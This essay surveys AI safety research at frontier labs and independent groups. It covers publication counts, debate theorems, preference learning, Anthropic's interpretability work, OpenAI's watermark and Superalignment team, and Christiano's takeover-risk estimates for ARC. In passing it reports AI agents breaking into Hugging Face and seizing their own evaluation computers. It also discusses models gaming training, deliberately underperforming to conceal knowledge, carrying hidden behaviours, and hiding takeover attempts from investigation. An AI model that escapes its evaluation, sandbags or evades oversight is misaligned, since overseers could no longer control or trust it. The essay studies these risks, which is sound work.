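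In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into the category that suited it best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
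| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a dangerous trait) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The "safety by design" category includes agent foundations and attempts to build AI systems with formal proofs of safety. The "honest AI" category includes eliciting latent knowledge. Together the two categories have five papers, about 6% of the total, and some of those may be experimental.

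The categories group papers by purpose, and theorists can work on any of them, so 6% is not the share of papers that are theory. For example, debate belongs to "enhancing human feedback", so a theorem about debate would count toward the largest category.

The search also missed some papers. Delaney and colleagues looked on the companies' websites, then searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Their table shows no papers on multi-agent safety, but they point out that DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. The same search could easily miss a theorem about agents if the paper's title didn't mention safety.

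Assigning papers by first author also affects the count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count from 2026, attributes 42 safety papers primarily to Google DeepMind, but the company's researchers appear on 107. Lab researchers often mentor outsiders or co-write their papers. Publication counts also exclude work that companies keep private.

Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by asking what companies had reason to study. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful, and expected little growth in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They were wrong about model organisms, at least at Anthropic, which they had mentioned as a possible exception. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists many such projects, including a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours that the company released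 in March 2026 to test auditing methods.

Their prediction about safety by design has held up better. The blog's index has nearly 80 entries from April 2022 to July 2026, and none of the summaries mentions a theorem or a proof. Almost all describe experiments on language models or tools for testing them. (Anthropic's interpretability team publishes most of its work elsewhere.)

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 255 of the 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 (20%) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 university papers (14%). But safety makes up a smaller share of the labs' research than of their papers, because they don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, as a commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out.

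Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. It also estimates how many people work on each research agenda, inside and outside the labs. It estimates that more than 500 work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model's outputs through further training, compared with 1 to 10 on ARC's heuristic arguments, 5 to 10 on asymptotic guarantees, and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda that Vanessa Kosoy leads.

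Eight of the agendas that Arb Research classes as theory have staff estimates, which add up to between 14 and 73 people. Some people are counted more than once because they work on several agendas. None of the eight entries lists a frontier lab as a funder. The total excludes general agent foundations, which has no estimate, and developmental interpretability, Timaeus's field, which has 10 to 50 people and appears under a different heading.

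These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader whose work the review covered reported that one section contained invented titles. Even so, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the number of people working on theory to approach the 500 who adjust models' outputs.

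### Learning from human preferences

The labs' most successful piece of long-term safety research is an experimental method. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without writing down a goal for them. A person watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices with the formula

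$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. If one clip scores 2 points more than the other, the model predicts that a person will prefer it 88% of the time. The system then trained to earn a high reward from this model. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices.

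"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presented a way to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic published its own version that April, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. It took about five years to get from the first paper to a product that millions of people used.

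Product cycles evidently didn't prevent this research, but the researchers had a working system to show at every stage, and the method made models more useful as well as better behaved. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer this kind of work to techniques that still need years of research. A proof about self-trust doesn't give a company a working system to show or make its models more useful.

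With this method, people may also reward a bad result if they can't tell it is bad, as ARC's vault example illustrates.

### Debate

At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which one won. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

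Irving and his co-authors explained what debate might achieve by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. With a single AI system, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can verify answers that have short proofs, such as a completed sudoku. Complexity theorists call the class of problems with such answers NP.

The claim that White can force a win from some position in a game usually has no short proof, because White needs a good reply to everything Black might do. If $m_1, m_2,\dots$ are the moves and $W$ means that White wins, the claim has the form

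$$\exists m_1\,\forall m_2\,\exists m_3\cdots\;W(m_1,m_2,m_3,\dots).$$

In a debate, one system plays White and the other plays Black in a single game, and the judge checks who won. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge learns the answer without examining any other line of play. With perfect debaters, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time.

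The accompanying experiment was small. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

The theorem assumes perfect play, which may require far more computation than any real system has. An honest debater could be right and still lose because it can't work out its next move. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras at Google DeepMind designed "doubly-efficient" debates to deal with this. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

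For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, each of which a person could check. They agree on the starting point, so there must be a first step on which they differ. The judge asks both for the state of the calculation halfway through. If their answers match, the first difference is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half. Repeating this about 20 times leaves a single step, which the judge checks. The honest debater only has to carry out the calculation correctly.

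Brown-Cohen and his co-authors extended their protocols to processes that involve chance and human judgement. But the protocols require a procedure that breaks the task into steps, and often nobody can write one down. When debaters make up their own steps, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible parts and hide the error where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called it obfuscated arguments.

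By 2025 Irving was at UK AISI, and he, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published a partial answer, the prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and labels its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding the hidden error. Say an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be true, and the estimator suspects that one is false but can't tell which. It can give every step a probability of 99%, which leaves the conclusion at only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$. The prover can't easily object unless it can show that a particular estimate is wrong.

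In the same example, if each step were 99.9% likely to be correct, the conclusion would be about 90% likely, so a difference too small for either debater to verify would reverse the verdict. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore has to assume a form of stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on such tiny changes. Arguments without this stability would have to be restated before this kind of debate could settle them, which may not always be possible.

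None of these theorems shows that ordinary training produces good debaters. Resolution, which is continuing the work, says debate is useless if safe strategies exist in theory but training can't reach them. It hopes learning theory, including the work on singular models that came from Timaeus, will help determine which strategies training reaches.

Debate is the clearest case of theory work continuing inside frontier labs. Irving worked on it at two of them, and Arb Research still listed Google as a funder in 2025, with Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind among the people involved. These researchers had enough time to prove theorems and enough support to publish them, but the companies supported only a small group.

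### Google DeepMind's theorems about agents

Google DeepMind also has a Causal Incentives Working Group, which Arb Research lists among the company's safety teams. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2022 paper from this line of work, *Discovering Agents*, as an example of agent foundations research. In it, Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A simple thermostat isn't an agent by that definition, because it would still turn the machine on in a cold room if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater.

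The group's members have also studied what a capable agent must know. In *General Agents Need World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model that predicts its environment. The proof shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices.

Imagine a robot that can pull a lever, which opens a door with some probability $p$. The experimenters know that the robot is competent but don't know $p$. They offer it two ways to succeed, and its first action commits it to one of them:

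- the door opens at most $k$ times in 100 pulls;
- the door opens more than $k$ times in 100 pulls.

A perfect agent chooses the more likely outcome. If $p=0.3$, it chooses "more than $k$" up to $k=29$ and "at most $k$" from $k=30$ onwards. The experimenters see where it switches and conclude that $p$ is about 0.3. By repeating this for every action and situation, they could reconstruct how the environment works. Longer goals give more accurate estimates, because the upper bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The argument fails for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because it may have no world model to extract.

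This theorem applies to agents in general, whether or not they are neural networks. It assumes the agent tries to achieve the goals the experimenters set, which is an obvious gap for alignment because a model that deliberately performed badly could conceal what it knew. The theorem also covers only environments with a limited number of states that the agent can observe completely. This excludes ARC's vault, where the camera doesn't show the important fact.

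Marcus Hutter, who works at Google DeepMind, has worked on questions even closer to MIRI's. Around 2000 he defined AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that stands outside its environment. His 2025 paper with Cole Wyeth, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proves that such an agent can go wrong in certain ways when it is part of its environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had raised the same objection to the textbook agent in 2018. Arb Research lists the 2025 paper under agent foundations.

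None of the three explanations for exclusion fits this work very well. The theorists wanted to be at the company and had time to do mathematics, and their managers evidently allowed it. In its official safety plan, the company doubts that theoretical guarantees will be ready in time, so it seems to give theory limited support. It may also have helped that anyone building a more capable agent would like to know whether it needs a world model, and that good machine learning conferences accept theorems of this kind. It would be harder to claim either advantage for a paper on the Löbian obstacle.

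### Anthropic's interpretability programme

Anthropic has studied the inner workings of neural networks since its founding in 2021. It wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found. They suspect this reflects the company's history and values more than any general commercial incentive.

The programme has included some theory. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues asked how a network could represent more features than it has neurons. In one of their models, two neurons represent five features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. When one feature is active, a reading of either neighbour picks up $\cos 72^\circ\approx0.31$ of its signal. The network can suppress small errors of this kind, and if the features are rarely active together, the benefit of storing all five outweighs the interference.

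This explained why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and it suggested looking for directions instead of neurons. A year later Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find such directions in a tiny language model. In May 2024 it published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model customers were using. Delaney and colleagues report that the researchers found features connected with deception and unsafe code, and could change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. The researchers acknowledged that they had not yet shown this would make models safer.

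A mathematical idea about toy networks reached a commercial model in about 20 months. That is a short time for this field, and Anthropic had something new to examine at each stage. The case is evidence against the claim that release schedules leave no time for basic research. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would support ten years of mathematics with no experiments to check it.

Another Anthropic project shows more directly how a lab's approach differs from a theorist's. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues took up ARC's problem of failures too rare for a test to catch. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a dangerous answer, tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and extended the trend. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

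Developers can use this result now, but it assumes that unseen cases follow the pattern of the sampled ones, which is the assumption ARC wants to avoid. It could therefore miss a model like the one Hilton imagined, which behaves well until 2032. The lab had enough time and staff, but its researchers picked the method that works on current models, as one would expect if lack of support is the main obstacle to theory.

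### A theorist at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a prominent complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He planned to stay for a year but stayed for two. OpenAI had created the kind of post that critics say is missing.

His best-known result from that period is a watermark, a hidden signal that shows a language model wrote a text. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$, and a program normally picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate. The program then chooses the token with the largest value of

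$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

The numbers $r_i$ look random to anyone without the key. The token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is also the one with the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. This second quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_i$, and the chance that event $i$ comes first is exactly $p_i$. Each token therefore appears as often as it would without the watermark, and readers notice no loss of quality.

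Someone with the key can add up $-\ln(1-r)$ over the tokens in a text. This averages 1 per token for ordinary text, and 1.5 for watermarked text if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Over 200 tokens, the totals are about 200 and 300. Chance typically moves the total for ordinary text by only about 14, so the two are easy to tell apart. The method is useless where only one token makes sense, and someone can remove the watermark by rewording the text.

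OpenAI built a prototype watermarking tool but didn't release it. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that nearly a third of ChatGPT users surveyed had said a watermark would put them off. A theorist had the time and support to produce an elegant method that worked, but the company still had a commercial reason not to use it.

The watermark also addressed problems of 2022, chiefly cheating and misinformation. Aaronson's work on ARC's conjectures appeared after he had left OpenAI. In 2025 he and John Dunbar proved when the outputs of a very wide random network are nearly independent. They proposed such networks as a test case for ARC's no-coincidence principle, because a surprising pattern in the outputs would then call for an explanation. A single career is too little evidence to tell whether OpenAI's needs drew him towards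 the watermark or he found it the most promising problem available.

### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work.

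OpenAI's Superalignment programme was long-term, but it consisted of experiments, with little mathematics. In its best-known study, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. They trained GPT-4 on the error-prone answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

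OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the 20% of computing power it was promised. At the end of 2025, Arb Research recorded "No named successor to Superalignment".

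Of all these cases, Superalignment is the best evidence that products crowd out long-term safety research. OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount of support and had recruited willing people, but by Leike's account, other work came first. Since the team did mostly experiments, its failure isn't evidence for or against the merits of theory. It does suggest that a theory group at OpenAI would also have been vulnerable, although mathematicians need far less computing power and so would have competed less with products for it.

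Leike moved to Anthropic and continued his work there. Anthropic also took up his team's problem of how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. In April 2026, it reported that autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to do this.

### People who left and money that followed

Christiano ran a team that aligned language models at OpenAI until he left in 2021, saying he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. Jacob Hilton, one of ARC's leading researchers, had also worked at OpenAI. Neither departure shows that the company refused to support theory. Christiano had published on debate while he was there, and a person may leave simply because an independent organisation can devote itself to one kind of research.

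Irving's career is harder to explain with a single reason. In 2019 he moved from one frontier lab, OpenAI, to another, DeepMind, where he did some of his best theoretical work. He joined UK AISI in 2024 and helped found Resolution in 2026. The founders' reasons for avoiding the labs suggest that both a lack of time and a preference for independence played a part by then, even though he had managed to do theory inside a lab.

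Labs can also fund theory without employing theorists. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Arb Research lists Google DeepMind among the funders of theoretical work on how several AI systems interact. This funding suggests that at least some people in the labs think theory is worth supporting, even where they don't want to build a large theory group of their own.

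However, funding doesn't solve the problem of access. Resolution expects that labs will keep some of their most capable models from the public for long periods and may be unwilling to share them with outside researchers who lack strong security. A theorist with a lab grant could then prove something about training but be unable to test it on those models.

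## How the programmes justify their payoff horizons

Theorists who expect powerful AI within a few years have to explain why anyone should fund research that may take longer. Their usual answer is that a project can be worth doing even if it will probably fail, as long as enough is at stake. Whether this holds for a particular project depends on four things: the chance that people will need the work, the chance that it succeeds in time, how much risk success would remove, and how much of its success depends on starting now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives figures for two of these and for the overall result, from which readers can roughly infer what he must believe about the other two.

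### Christiano's odds

The risk in question is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. Let $q$ be the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In the cases where they do, let $s$ be the chance that the research succeeds in time, and $d$ the amount by which success lowers the probability of a takeover. Finally, let $c$ be the share of the credit that belongs to starting now. If a project has a 10% chance of success when it starts today and a 5% chance when it starts in three years, $c$ is one half. Then

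$$\text{reduction in risk}=q\times s\times d\times c.$$

Christiano puts $q$ at 20–30%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete, which can serve as $s$ if ARC is equally likely to succeed whether or not existing methods fail. He expects success to cut the risk of takeover "by a lot" and thinks that working now makes success significantly more likely, but he puts no number on either. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including some smaller ways it might help, could lower the total risk from 20% to 19.6%. He calls this a couple of percent, meaning 2% of the existing risk. That is 0.4 percentage points, or a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

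This calculation leaves out the smaller benefits for now and assumes that all the credit goes to working now. With a 10% chance of success, success would have to remove 4 percentage points of risk, a fifth of the total, to give an average reduction of 0.4 points. If only half the credit goes to working now, success would have to remove two fifths of the total risk.

ARC's research is a backup, so most of its benefit should come in cases where existing methods fail. The last column of the table gives the value of $d$ that Christiano's result requires if existing methods fail a quarter of the time and ARC's research helps only in those cases.

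| Credit for working now | Share of total takeover risk that success must remove | Drop in takeover risk needed where existing methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 16 points |
| Half | 40% | 32 points |
| A quarter | 80% | 64 points |

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a takeover is 50% if existing methods break down and 10% if they don't. With a one-quarter chance of breakdown, the total is 20%, the same as Christiano's. The chance of a takeover in the breakdown case could then fall by 16 or 32 points, but not by 64, because it starts at 50%. On these assumptions, his figures are consistent only if working now deserves at least about a third of the credit, or if the smaller benefits are larger than they sound.

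One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought Christiano's probabilities were inconsistent, since he also considers it fairly likely that developers will apply workable methods badly and lose control. Christiano replied that existing methods could fail without leading to a takeover, because people might find new methods or agree not to build AI they can't control.

Whether one chance in 250 is good depends on what else the same people could do. Christiano thinks very few options compete with it. He adds that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall a great deal. For example, if 50 projects each removed 2% of whatever risk the others left, a 20% risk would fall to about 7%. But this requires 50 projects that don't duplicate one another, and enough capable people to run them.

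### Judgement and evidence

None of the inputs comes from data. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains three lectures from November 2026. In them, Christiano said he knows of no quantitative model or set of similar past events for calculating the risk of takeover. He called any figure "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". He thought that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover something like a coin flip, and that the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

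If the starting risk is 50%, removing 2% of it lowers the risk by one percentage point, which strengthens the case for ARC. But the rush that raises the risk also leaves ARC less time, so the 10% estimate of its chance of success would be too high.

That 10% has more evidence behind it than the other inputs, because ARC has published results. It depends on two claims: that good explanations exist and that an algorithm can find them efficiently enough. Christiano is much more confident of the first, so suppose the chances are 90% and 40%. The chance that both are true is then 36%, and to reach 10% overall, ARC needs about a 28% chance of doing everything else before the deadline, including making its methods work on real-world data. ARC can't yet explain a trained network with 432 weights, so it would be hard to show that 28% is a better guess than 5%.

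Even if the ambitious goals were reached, a developer would still need a mathematical target to align the model to. Christiano defines these goals as finding explanations automatically, making this work for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Michael Winer suspects that ARC's tools could train a model towards a suitable target if they work at all, but he says that ARC won't be able to test this for years. $d$ has to account for the chance that this training fails, which makes a large value of $d$ harder to believe.

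The estimates come from Christiano, who runs ARC, in a post that also advertises jobs there. He doesn't seem to be overselling ARC, though. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s "dangerous moment"*, he told reporters in October that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, and that its research probably won't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI.

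### If existing methods fail

A backup is most useful when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main plan. Christiano expects ARC's methods to work even if capable models learn to game their training and existing methods fail as a result, and he considers ARC's methods the most promising single backup.

One objection is that nobody may need the theory these programmes hope to produce. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

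Garriga-Alonso gave two main reasons for optimism. First, models learn a good deal about what people value from the human writing they train on, which researchers didn't expect when the leading systems learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Second, models have improved smoothly, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly arguing that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

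If people like these are right and $q$ is 5% instead of 25%, ARC's expected contribution falls from 0.4 points to 0.08. The first reason is the weaker one. A model needs to understand human values to behave well, but a model that optimises only for good scores can use the same understanding to look well behaved. Steady improvement is better evidence, at least while people can recognise the failures.

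In July 2026, after these optimists had given their views, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano argues that going from a model that hacks a company for reward to one that tries to take over a government requires nothing conceptually new. He expects more capable models to behave similarly on a larger scale.

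The incident is evidence that developers can lose control, but weaker evidence that existing methods have reached their limit. Christiano says developers could push those methods much harder. If the agents escaped because OpenAI applied the methods carelessly, the remedy is to apply them properly. In the example with a 20% total risk, 7.5 percentage points come from cases where existing methods could have worked. A researcher who helps a lab apply them well might remove more risk from those cases than ARC would remove from the others.

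### Time bought by other work

If existing methods fail, monitoring and restrictions on AI systems may still delay a disaster. Christiano's second argument is that if nobody has a better method when the delay begins, people may spend that time working out where to start. He expects the delay to last months or years rather than decades, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

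A simple example shows when an early start matters. Suppose existing methods fail three years from now and governments then manage a two-year pause.

- If an alternative takes one year to develop, researchers can do all the work during the pause, and nobody needed to begin today.
- If it takes four years, researchers who begin today will finish in time and those who wait for the pause won't.
- If it takes ten years, both groups will be too late.

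The early start decides the outcome only if the work takes between two and five years. A longer pause moves this range upwards. Nobody knows how long ARC's remaining work will take, so the argument shows only that $c$ might be large.

A critic can also say that later researchers will have seen how the old methods failed and may have AI systems that speed up the research. An hour of work during the pause could then achieve as much as many hours today, in which case most of the credit should go to the people who do that later work.

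Christiano replies that seeing the failure probably won't teach researchers much, because he thinks its general form is already clear. His evidence is an essay from 2016, written before the current type of language model existed, that gave his best guess about what powerful AI would look like. He considers it a good description of AI in 2026 and expects the remaining changes to be smaller than those of the past ten years. That supports starting early, though he is judging his own forecast. He also says the essay put too much weight on inventing new methods. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go to building scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

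He expects the period when AI could help to be chaotic, with urgent threats taking up most people's attention. AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good at first but turns out to be worthless, and even very capable ones would find some work hard to divide up and finish in a short time. People would then have to decide quickly whether to trust unfamiliar results. He concludes that AI will help, but not enough to make preparation pointless. This is a sensible reason to have a definite problem and some tested ideas ready, but a weaker reason to try to finish the whole theory beforehand.

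### If powerful AI comes late

Forecasts published in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. In an interview recorded in June and summarised by Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving of Resolution said it could arrive within two to three years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expects AI to fully automate AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that outperforms every human on the job is around 2033.

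The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, given that it arrives before 2100. Under its demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Christiano's estimate concerns a different event, which explains part of the gap between the two forecasts. Still, a theorist who accepts the survey has decades to work, while one who accepts Christiano's estimate may have months.

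Someone who can't decide whether powerful AI will come early or late may still have a reason to plan for late arrival. Suppose the two are equally likely, and a project has a 2% chance of success if AI comes early and 18% if it comes late. The overall chance is 10%, and nine tenths of it comes from late arrival. The theorist can therefore concentrate on the cases where there is time to finish, without believing that they are more likely. Agent foundations depends heavily on this reasoning, since Gillen expects his team's work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon.

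But late arrival also gives everyone else more time. If researchers have 25 years, a project that starts five years from now may do nearly as well as one that starts today, so starting today earns less credit. In the next table, $q$ is still 25% and $d$ is still 32 points. The chances of success and shares of credit are made up to show the pattern.

| Powerful AI arrives | Chance of success in time | Credit for working now | Reduction in risk |
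|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 1% | 90% | 0.07 points |
| In about seven years | 15% | 50% | 0.60 points |
| In about 25 years | 40% | 10% | 0.32 points |

With these numbers, theory is most valuable when AI arrives late enough for researchers to finish but early enough that they need to start now. Even if rushing doubled $q$ in the two-year case, the reduction would be only 0.14 points.

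Work done today could matter more in the 25-year case than the table allows. A field that loses its researchers and funding may take a long time to recover, and people who keep it going now would deserve credit for some of what their successors achieve. This is a reason to maintain a small field through a lean period, whether or not any particular theorem is ready by a particular date.

### Results along the way

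A programme could also be useful without reaching its final goal. Resolution emphasises this possibility most. It expects some ideas from agent foundations and heuristic arguments, which began with distant goals, to improve how developers already train language models. It also hopes to combine incomplete results from different fields, so that no one theory has to be complete. For example, singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention would most influence a model, but not which behaviour to aim for. Debate and other forms of oversight might help with that.

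Resolution believes these combinations depend on frequent contact. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will do so only about six times, while people in the same building can talk every day.

Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, so they plan to pursue many. If six projects each had a 5% chance of success and their results were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 26%. But the projects share a deadline, so their results are not independent. If superintelligence comes before any of them is ready, all six fail, and adding a seventh would hardly help.

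The best objection to relying on partial results is that theory has so far produced few of practical use. Resolution itself says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. It presents this as a reason to found a larger organisation with more engineers, but the same record could equally mean that the ideas don't transfer.

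This argument helps ARC less than it helps Resolution, because ARC wants an exhaustive explanation of everything a model has learned. Christiano says that ARC doesn't expect to settle for a coarser explanation when it moves to larger models. An explanation that covers most of a network might omit the part that causes a disaster. He does describe some useful intermediate goals, such as estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if investigated. That estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt. He thinks good answers to questions of this kind would provide most of what people want, although a model might still arrange for the investigation to find nothing.

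Partial results could also do harm. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* suggested that anyone who can compress the explanation of an AI system's abilities may be able to build the same abilities more cheaply. This harm would be subtracted from the benefit in the formula, and it could come before the benefit because a company can use a more efficient model immediately. Resolution intends to publish quickly by default, but will first review whether results could be misused.

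### Deadlines and early failure

The programmes have set themselves very different deadlines.

| Programme | Stated horizon | What it hopes to have by then |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | The next few years; failure may show within 6–12 months | Automatic explanations good enough to predict a trained model's behaviour |
| Resolution | 2–3 years | Some effect on how developers train the largest models |
| Timaeus | 6–12 months, as of early 2025 | Demonstrated safety improvements on frontier models |
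| Resolution's agent foundations team | None | Better definitions of trust, reasoning and agency |

Resolution's horizon is about as long as the time Irving thinks may remain before superintelligence. In June 2026 it was aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years, so it might reach full size just as superintelligence arrives. Irving thinks the labs' plans might work, but he also thinks nobody has compelling evidence that they will. Resolution could therefore be useful by finding an obstacle to those plans, which may take less time than finding a way around it.

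Christiano says that ARC is now making a specific technical bet that experiments could refute. More unusually, he says that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In an older description on its website, ARC said only that it expected to continue with theory until it became more pessimistic about the chances of progress or grew enough to branch out.

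Funding a project that will probably fail costs less on average if failure can be detected early. Suppose ARC has a 90% chance of failing, and half of those failures would become clear within a year. A funder willing to pay for four years, but who stops once failure is clear, will pay for about 2.7 years on average. If the project hasn't clearly failed after the first year, its chance of success rises from 10% to about 18%.

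This works only if people agree on what failure looks like. Winer writes that ARC needs good examples of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator, even in simple models of computation, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training. One test of success is whether ARC can explain the AlgZoo networks. A harder test would be to explain the small neural network that the chess program Stockfish uses to judge positions, starting with ways to predict how random games will end without playing them. He thinks that would be perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

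These are much better tests than a general promise of progress, but none has a date. ARC has also responded to earlier setbacks by changing its plan. It moved on from its original approach to eliciting latent knowledge within a year of publishing it, and has since dropped the plan for explanations that Matolcsi criticised. Christiano said in a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's answers had become clearer and "much bolder". Bold claims are easier to refute, provided ARC keeps them long enough for them to be tested.

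MIRI's leaders drew the opposite conclusion from a short deadline and put policy ahead of research. Their timelines were, if anything, longer than Christiano's are now. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. A shorter deadline therefore can't explain why MIRI chose differently from ARC and Resolution.

The larger difference is in $s$, which MIRI's leaders considered very small because the field understood far too little. That makes the product very small however much is at stake, and the main hope is to get more time. They also considered an international agreement to halt AI progress very unlikely, but more likely than any other plan they knew of. One person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety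 standards would influence regulators and labs more than public campaigning would.

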